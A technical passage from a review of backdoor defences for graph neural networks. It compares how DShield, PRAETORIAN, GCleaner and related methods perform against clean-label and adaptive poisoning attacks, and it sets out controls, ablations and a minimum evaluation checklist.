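PRAETORIAN's weak point is a clean-label attack with a one-node trigger. A single node has no internal pattern to detect, and removing it changes little when the poisoned node already belongs to the target class. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, a version of DPGBA had a success rate of 53.74% without a defence and 18.09% with PRAETORIAN, which found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. With 40 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found 60.5% of them, and the attack's success rate was 0.44%.

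Zhao and colleagues got better results against a different clean-label attack, a version of UGBA, using three simple tests. The tests look for nodes whose attribute values vary unusually widely, pairs of linked nodes that the network represents very differently, and nodes with unusually confident predictions. With these tests, the attack's success rate was at most 3.76% on four graphs. The first test is easy to reproduce on Cora, where it amounts to counting words. Each paper's attributes are zeros and ones marking which words it contains, so their standard deviation depends only on the number of words. A typical paper with 18 words has a standard deviation of 0.11, and adding 29 words raises it to 0.18.

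PRAETORIAN isn't a natural choice for detecting altered attributes. Its influence score covers only a node's neighbours, whereas an attribute trigger has its largest effect on the node that carries it. In the earlier example with three neighbours, that effect was about 2.4 times as large. Yang and colleagues tested only triggers made of added nodes.

### How DShield did in another team's test

Sui and colleagues included DShield in a comparison on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Flickr. They studied encoders, models that learn to describe nodes without using labels, which a defender might download from a third party. Their five attacks changed no labels. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over the 20 combinations of attack and graph:

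| Defence | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.62% | 88.29% |
| E-SAGE | 15.63% | 29.92% |
| BloGBaD | 9.98% | 23.64% |
| SimGuard | 9.03% | 15.91% |
| DShield | 2.01% | 8.79% |
| GDetox | 0.27% | 3.65% |

BloGBaD filters nodes by clustering, and SimGuard uses contrastive learning to train a trigger detector. GDetox, Sui and colleagues' own method, first improves a copy of the suspect encoder by further training without labels, then trains the suspect encoder to imitate that copy. DShield came second, with an average attack success rate of about 5%. Its rates against CGBR, the attack on attributes, were between 4.5% and 4.9%.

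This is encouraging for a method based on attribute scores, because DShield was tested outside its usual setting. It normally compares nodes that have the same label, but Sui and colleagues ran all the defences without labels, so they must have changed part of its procedure. That could explain why GCBA had a success rate of 7.13% on Cora in their tests and 1.11% in Yu and colleagues' own tests, though the two teams also poisoned different numbers of nodes.

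Sui and colleagues attribute DShield's remaining errors to the unchanged labels, which leave no mismatch between a node and its label for it to detect. This explains why its semantic branch would fail, but its attribute branch doesn't need a mismatch, and their results don't separate the two branches. DShield also reduced accuracy more than GDetox did. Under GRBA, an attack designed for training without labels, accuracy on Cora fell from 83.33% to 78.45% with DShield and to 81.85% with GDetox.

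### Choosing the second check

When two checks disagree, the type of disagreement helps explain the cause. If attribute scores flag a paper but CoGBD doesn't, the paper may just contain strong topic words, or the trigger may resemble its neighbours, as SPEAR's did on Flickr. Adding the suspicious words to papers from other classes can distinguish between these explanations. If CoGBD flags a paper but its attribute scores look normal, the paper's unusual attributes may not affect the model's prediction, or the trigger may be suppressing evidence in a way the gradient doesn't capture. Deleting the unusual words and running the model again tests for the second possibility.

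Which two checks to combine depends on what the defender suspects. A defender without labels can still use the two reconstruction-based scores, since neither needs a classifier. When the type of attack is unknown, CoGBD is a reasonable starting point because Pan and colleagues tested it on both added nodes and altered attributes. Their attacks also gave the poisoned nodes the target label, so a defender who suspects a clean-label attack needs the attribute scores as well.

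| Suspicion | First check | Second check | What the second check adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered attributes | Attribute scores, as in DShield, with a deletion test | CoGBD's reconstruction error | Evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect model |
| Added nodes | PRAETORIAN | RIGBD, comparing probabilities within each class | A direct test of whether predictions depend on particular edges |
| Unknown | CoGBD | Attribute scores, then edge dropping on the flagged nodes | Whether the model relies on attributes or on edges |
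| No labels | CoGBD's reconstruction error | PRAETORIAN's correlation score | Repeated patterns that fit in with their neighbours |

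## Retraining without the flagged nodes and measuring the result

Once DShield has a list of flagged nodes, it trains a new model. It could simply leave the flagged nodes' labels out of the training loss, but Yu and colleagues go further and penalise the new model for classifying those nodes well:

$$L=L_{\text{kept}}-\gamma\log L_{\text{flagged}}.$$

$L_{\text{kept}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss over the kept labelled nodes, computed on the whole graph. $L_{\text{flagged}}$ is the same average over the flagged nodes, computed on a reduced graph that contains only the edges touching at least one flagged node. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

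Yu and colleagues added the penalty because some attackers optimise their triggers to fool many different models. A new model could respond to such a trigger without training on a poisoned node's label. Message passing is another reason for the penalty, because a poisoned theory paper stays in the graph and its neighbours, many of them also theory papers, still receive its trigger words. In the earlier two-layer example, a neighbour's words had about 40% of the weight of a paper's own words. A kept neighbour labelled "Theory" can therefore still link the trigger to that class, though more weakly.

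The logarithm makes the penalty effective even when the model is very confident. If there is one flagged node and the model gives its label a probability $p$, the penalty pushes the margin down with a strength of

$$\gamma\,\frac{1-p}{-\ln p}.$$

This strength is almost exactly $\gamma$ at $p=0.99$ and about $0.39\gamma$ at $p=0.1$. Without the logarithm, it would be only $0.01\gamma$ at $p=0.99$, because of the same saturation that shrinks loss gradients.

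### Why the penalty lowers clean accuracy

In a clean-label attack, the flagged papers have correct labels, so the penalty trains the model to misclassify genuine theory papers. The model can do this without doing worse on other papers by giving the trigger a negative weight. In the four-attribute example, changing the trigger's weight from 3 to −3 lowers paper $v$'s margin from 0.8 to −1.2, while papers that never receive the trigger keep their margins.

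In practice, the effect also reaches clean papers. A flagged paper's prediction depends partly on its neighbours' words, so the penalty can reduce the weight of genuine theory words. Kept papers also receive attributes from flagged neighbours, some of which the model now treats as evidence against the class. Clean papers on the flagged list make this worse because they have no trigger, so the penalty falls on genuine words instead.

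Cutting every edge between flagged and kept nodes would stop this exchange, but those edges are mostly real citations that help classify the kept papers. Yu and colleagues therefore regard some loss of accuracy as unavoidable. They tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 1 on Cora and found that larger values lowered attack success.

### Repairing a trained model instead

Retraining requires the training graph. Someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have that graph and would then have to repair the model directly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed GCleaner for this case in *No Matter What You Do*. It works on models that classify whole graphs and needs a small set of clean graphs, by default 3% of the data.

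GCleaner first searches for a trigger. A backdoored model produces very similar outputs for graphs that carry the trigger, whatever else they contain. In four attacks, the average similarity of these outputs was between 0.79 and 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for graphs without the trigger. GCleaner therefore replaces the least important nodes of clean graphs with a small artificial subgraph and adjusts the subgraph until the outputs for different graphs become similar.

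It then removes the model's response to the recovered trigger. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets some further training on clean graphs and then stays fixed. A second copy, the student, trains to minimise

$$\lVert S(G')-S(G)\rVert^2+\lVert S(G)-T(G)\rVert^2,$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the logits of the student and the teacher, $G$ is a clean graph, and $G'$ is the same graph with the recovered trigger. The first term makes the trigger irrelevant, and the second keeps the student's answers on clean graphs close to the teacher's. A third term makes the Grad-CAM importance maps of $G$ and $G'$ similar in each layer.

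Across four attacks and four datasets, GCleaner reduced attack success rates from between 77% and 100% to under 7%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. When the clean graphs came from a different dataset, which was tested on only one dataset, attack success rates were still between 9% and 13%.

On that dataset, the GCleaner experiments also included filtering the training graphs with XGBD and retraining on the rest. Attacks then succeeded 9% to 32% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% for GCleaner. Zhang and colleagues explain that even a few missed poisoned graphs can preserve a backdoor. DShield has the same weakness in principle, because its penalty covers only the nodes it has flagged.

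GCleaner is not yet an alternative to DShield for altered node attributes. The GCleaner paper describes node classification as an open problem, and the defender in Yu and colleagues' setting has no trusted clean data. An adapted version might search for a set of words that gives many different papers the same prediction, but common topic words could have the same effect.

### Results against clean-label attacks

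Yu and colleagues tested DShield with a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT). Each figure below is the mean of three runs. The accuracy columns show the percentage-point change from the undefended model.

| Graph and attack | GCN: success without defence | With DShield | Accuracy change | GAT: success without defence | With DShield | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCBA | 81.74% | 1.11% | −3.56 | 96.92% | 2.21% | −1.76 |
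| Cora, PerCBA | 84.87% | 3.41% | −1.55 | 85.06% | 0.62% | −2.34 |
| PubMed, GCBA | 78.86% | 1.91% | −1.06 | 85.73% | 0.00% | −0.20 |
| PubMed, PerCBA | 100.00% | 8.09% | −1.54 | 100.00% | 0.02% | +0.80 |
| Flickr, GCBA | 60.48% | 1.66% | −0.42 | 88.00% | 0.00% | −1.06 |
| Flickr, PerCBA | 7.05% | 0.04% | 0.00 | 99.13% | 0.01% | −1.53 |
| OGBN-arXiv, GCBA | 26.84% | 0.00% | −0.47 | 41.86% | 0.00% | +2.53 |
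| OGBN-arXiv, PerCBA | 18.06% | 0.00% | +0.11 | 92.79% | 0.00% | +4.25 |

These results are very good, but some are weak evidence for the defence because the attack barely worked even without it. With the GCN, this was true of PerCBA on Flickr (7.05% success) and of both attacks on OGBN-arXiv. The GAT results are more informative for PerCBA, which succeeded over 90% of the time on both graphs without a defence and almost never with DShield.

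Three runs are too few to measure small changes in accuracy. For GCBA on Cora, the GCN's drop of 3.56 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The drop of 1.55 points for PerCBA is about equal to its standard error and could be chance. The gain of 4.25 points on OGBN-arXiv is surprising because removing training labels should not help that much. The defended and undefended networks may have had different training settings.

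A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless accuracy is reported too. Random smoothing, a rival defence, trains on randomly sampled parts of the graph. In one comparison on Flickr with the GAT, it reduced the success rate of all seven attacks to zero. But accuracy was 40.35% for every attack, with no variation between runs, compared with about 49% without a defence. The network had probably put every node in a single class that was not the attacker's target.

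DShield was more consistent across attacks than the other defenses. On Cora with the GCN, for example, a version of XGBD reduced GCBA's success rate to 4.61% but left PerCBA's at 80.69%.

### Where attack success stayed high

DShield did worst against some of the attacks that add nodes and relabel the poisoned ones:

| Attack and graph | GCN: without defence | With DShield | GAT: without defence | With DShield |
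|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, PubMed | 62.84% | 35.91% | 50.61% | 19.08% |
| TRAP, PubMed | 48.34% | 45.77% | 47.52% | 46.14% |
| GB-FGSM, OGBN-arXiv | 82.91% | 35.72% | 80.55% | 32.01% |
| GTA, OGBN-arXiv | 52.11% | 0.92% | 80.87% | 31.89% |

Another attack, TLN, adds nodes with attributes typical of the target class. Its success rate on PubMed was 49.99% without a defence and 40.97% with DShield.

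Some of this remaining success might occur without any backdoor. For example, an added node with typical "Theory" words may make any accurate model more likely to classify a neighbouring paper as "Theory". The control is to attach the same trigger to test nodes and classify them with a model trained on the unpoisoned graph. Only a success rate above that model's rate is evidence of a backdoor.

Yu and colleagues ran this control for five attacks. On PubMed, four of the control rates were between 38% and 40%, and the fifth was 3.82%. SBA's remaining 35.91% could therefore be entirely unrelated to a backdoor. TRAP's rate was a little above the usual control rate both without DShield (48.34%) and with it (45.77%), so TRAP may have planted only a weak backdoor, which DShield hardly changed.

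These are only estimates, because Yu and colleagues published no control for SBA or TRAP. The one result of 3.82% also shows how much the rate can depend on the trigger. On OGBN-arXiv the control rates were all below 5%, so the rates of 32% to 36% that remained for GB-FGSM and GTA look more like a surviving backdoor. GB-FGSM still needs its own control, though, because its optimised triggers might also work on an unpoisoned model.

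Part of the 40% on PubMed may not come from triggers. Yu and colleagues' published commands target a class that contains about 39% of the papers in the standard version of PubMed and about 8% of those in Cora. Most of the control rates are close to these shares. An accurate model would produce such rates if the tests included papers that already belonged to the target class, although the published definition of attack success excludes such papers.

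### Success rates below the control

DShield often reduced attack success far below the control rate. In a PubMed test that combined the UGBA and LGCB attacks, the attack success rate was 37.92% for the unpoisoned model and 0.15% for the defended model. If retraining only removed the backdoor, the two rates should be similar.

The penalty is a likely cause, because it rewards the model for treating the trigger as evidence against the target class. The defended model can then predict that class less often than a clean model would. In the four-attribute example, suppose a genuine theory paper has two neighbours and a margin of 0.6. With a trigger weight of −3, adding the trigger lowers the margin to −0.4 and changes the prediction to "other".

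This blocks the original attack but gives an attacker a way to move papers out of the target class. If that class were "fraudulent", for example, the trigger could hide a fraudulent transaction. A defender can test for this by adding the trigger to clean test papers that belong to the target class. If the defended model misclassifies many more of them than an unpoisoned model does, the penalty is too strong and $\gamma$ should be smaller.

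### The ablation and the missing test

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to find out what each part contributes. Yu and colleagues removed UMAP, the step that shortens the masked rows before clustering, and two parts of the model trained without labels. These were the training term that reconstructs node attributes and the rule that protects important edges and attributes from random dropping. Against GCBA, the success rates were:

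| Graph | Attributes per node | Full DShield | Without UMAP | Without reconstruction | With random dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 1.11% | 74.54% | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| PubMed | 500 | 1.91% | 15.91% | 1.07% | 0.95% |
| Flickr | 500 | 1.66% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OGBN-arXiv | 128 | 0.00% | 4.87% | 0.20% | 1.09% |

UMAP is essential on Cora and matters much less on the other datasets. Yu and colleagues explain this by the number of attributes, but that can't be the only reason, because PubMed and Flickr both have 500 and, of the two, only PubMed needed UMAP.

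The other two parts made little difference against GCBA but mattered against UGBA, which relabels its poisoned nodes. Removing either one raised UGBA's success rate on Cora from 1.33% to 63.84%. The published Cora figures for the two removals are identical, including the standard deviations and the accuracy, so one may be a copying error. The figures for the other graphs do differ, and those for PubMed and OGBN-arXiv support the same conclusion.

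The ablation doesn't show how much the gradients contribute to finding poisoned nodes, because no test removed the gradient mask from the comparison of nodes. With random dropping, the mask no longer protected attributes while the label-free model trained, but DShield still multiplied the attributes by the mask before passing them to UMAP. In the linear network discussed earlier, all nodes with the same label had the same mask, so any difference between their masked rows came from the attributes themselves.

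The missing experiment is to run the same procedure on unmasked attributes, by replacing every zero in the mask with a one. The attack, the poisoned papers, the random seeds and all other settings should stay the same. DShield should also use only the attribute matrix, since the semantic matrix might find the poisoned papers without any help from the mask. Four versions would be worth comparing:

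| Attributes passed to UMAP | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| All attributes, unmasked | Whether the altered words alone give the poisoned papers away |
| Attributes times DShield's mask | How much the mask adds |
| Attributes times a mask from a network with random weights | Whether the mask needs a trained model |
| Attributes times the margin gradient | Whether the size of the scores helps as well as the sign |

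The test should mainly measure, before retraining, the share of poisoned papers found and the share of clean papers wrongly flagged. The final attack success rate alone could hide a difference between masked and unmasked attributes, because the penalty may remove a backdoor even when DShield has found only some of the poisoned papers. If unmasked attributes worked as well as masked ones, DShield would still be a useful defence, but its success would not be evidence that gradients reveal a backdoor. The mask may also matter more for small triggers, so the test should include some with far fewer than 200 altered attributes.

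One run of DShield on Cora takes about 65 seconds, so 20 runs of each version against both clean-label attacks would take under three hours, not counting the time to create the attacks.

The GCleaner experiments include a test of this kind. Without importance maps, a simple subgraph attack succeeded 13.01% of the time after the repair. The rate was 6.64% with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78% with integrated gradients. Maps from GNNExplainer, which does not rely on a single gradient calculation, raised it to 16.95%. Gradients clearly helped in this test, but GCleaner used them to score the nodes of whole graphs and repair a model, so the result may not carry over to DShield's attribute mask.

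### Attackers who know the defence

Yu and colleagues also designed two attacks for an attacker who knows how DShield works. AdaCA is a clean-label attack meant to make poisoned nodes look ordinary after UMAP. AdaDA changes the labels of its poisoned nodes and is meant to make them look ordinary to a model trained without labels.

| Attack and graph | Without defence | Unpoisoned model | With DShield | Accuracy change with DShield |
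|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCA, Cora | 89.85% | 9.47% | 0.74% | −1.36 |
| AdaCA, PubMed | 87.88% | 3.82% | 5.68% | −2.53 |
| AdaCA, Flickr | 68.29% | 3.03% | 5.85% | +0.94 |
| AdaCA, OGBN-arXiv | 19.57% | 4.60% | 5.16% | −0.45 |
| AdaDA, Cora | 84.51% | 7.75% | 4.43% | −7.21 |
| AdaDA, PubMed | 88.72% | 40.23% | 32.61% | −6.05 |
| AdaDA, Flickr | 94.25% | 2.91% | 0.00% | +0.25 |
| AdaDA, OGBN-arXiv | 86.67% | 0.87% | 5.89% | +0.40 |

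With DShield in place, AdaCA's trigger succeeded only slightly more often than it did on an unpoisoned control model. AdaDA's success rate on OGBN-arXiv stayed about five percentage points above the control. AdaDA did more damage to accuracy on Cora and PubMed, where it fell by six to seven points. An attacker may therefore still be able to make the defence reduce the model's accuracy, even if the backdoor doesn't survive.

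Yu and colleagues attribute these results to the attacker having to finish the trigger before the defender trains the label-free model or runs UMAP. The attacker can test triggers on private versions of both, but the defender's versions will have different parameters, so a trigger that evades detection in the attacker's tests may not evade the defender.

This is a plausible explanation but not a guarantee. The attackers in these experiments never see the defender's classifier either, and their triggers still work on it. A trigger designed to pass UMAP might transfer in the same way, especially if the attacker practised on many versions of it. AdaCA tested only the UMAP step, and neither attack tried to change the gradient scores. The 2026 clean-label attack by Zhang and colleagues does target importance scores. Its success rate stayed above 80% against every defence in its main comparison,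 but that comparison did not include DShield.

Yu and colleagues also combined pairs of attacks with different target classes. DShield kept the attack success rate below 10% in all but one of these tests. When GCBA and PerCBA poisoned PubMed together, 13.39% of attacks succeeded, compared with the control rate of 39.52%.

### Running time

DShield trains several models and clusters every class, so it takes much longer than pruning edges. These are the times against GCBA, in seconds:

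| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGBN-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| XGBD with GNNExplainer | 202 | 1,585 | 769 | 774 |
| DShield | 65 | 193 | 1,052 | 1,230 |
| DShield with cuML | 20 | 44 | 150 | 179 |

The last row uses cuML, a library that runs UMAP and HDBSCAN on a graphics processor. It cuts the time on OGBN-arXiv from about 20 minutes to three, which is acceptable for a check that a defender runs once before deploying a model. Running DShield with ten random seeds, to see which nodes it flags every time, would take about half an hour on that graph.

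### A minimum evaluation

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including the DShield paper. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time. About 73% tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, which matters because a defence can easily reduce attack success by ruining the model.

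Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments, all on images. Of the defences they repeated ten times under the same conditions, more than half varied widely in attack success. Some defences did serious harm even when there was no attack. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, average accuracy on unpoisoned data was 3.6% with one defence, compared with 72% to 91% for undefended models.

DShield's behaviour on a clean graph is harder to judge. Accuracy was about 78% in three of the five unpoisoned tests on Cora and about 84% in the other two. Yu and colleagues describe these tests only as training without triggers, so it is unclear whether DShield was running. If it was running in the three tests with 78% accuracy, a false alarm reduces accuracy by about six points.

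The first six rows below adapt Abad and colleagues' recommendations to defences based on attribute scores. The last three cover problems specific to these defences.

| Test | What to report | DShield's published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Varied conditions | Sparse and dense attributes, several kinds of network, old and recent attacks | Four graphs, two kinds of network and twelve attacks, though not every combination |
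| An attacker who knows the defence | Success against each main step, including the attribute scores | Two attacks, neither aimed at the scores |
| No attack | Accuracy and number of flagged nodes when the defence runs on a clean graph | Unclear whether DShield was running; no count of flagged nodes |
| Running time | Time with the defence and for ordinary training on the same hardware | Times for seven defences, but not for ordinary training |
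| Repeated runs | Mean and spread, preferably over at least ten runs | Mean and standard deviation over three runs |
| Code and settings | Public code, and equal effort in tuning each rival defence | Public code and example commands |
| Trigger on an unpoisoned model | The control rate for every attack | Five attacks only |
| Detection before retraining | Shares of poisoned and clean nodes flagged | A combined score (F1) for two attacks on Cora |
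| Removing the scores | The same procedure on unmasked attributes | Missing |
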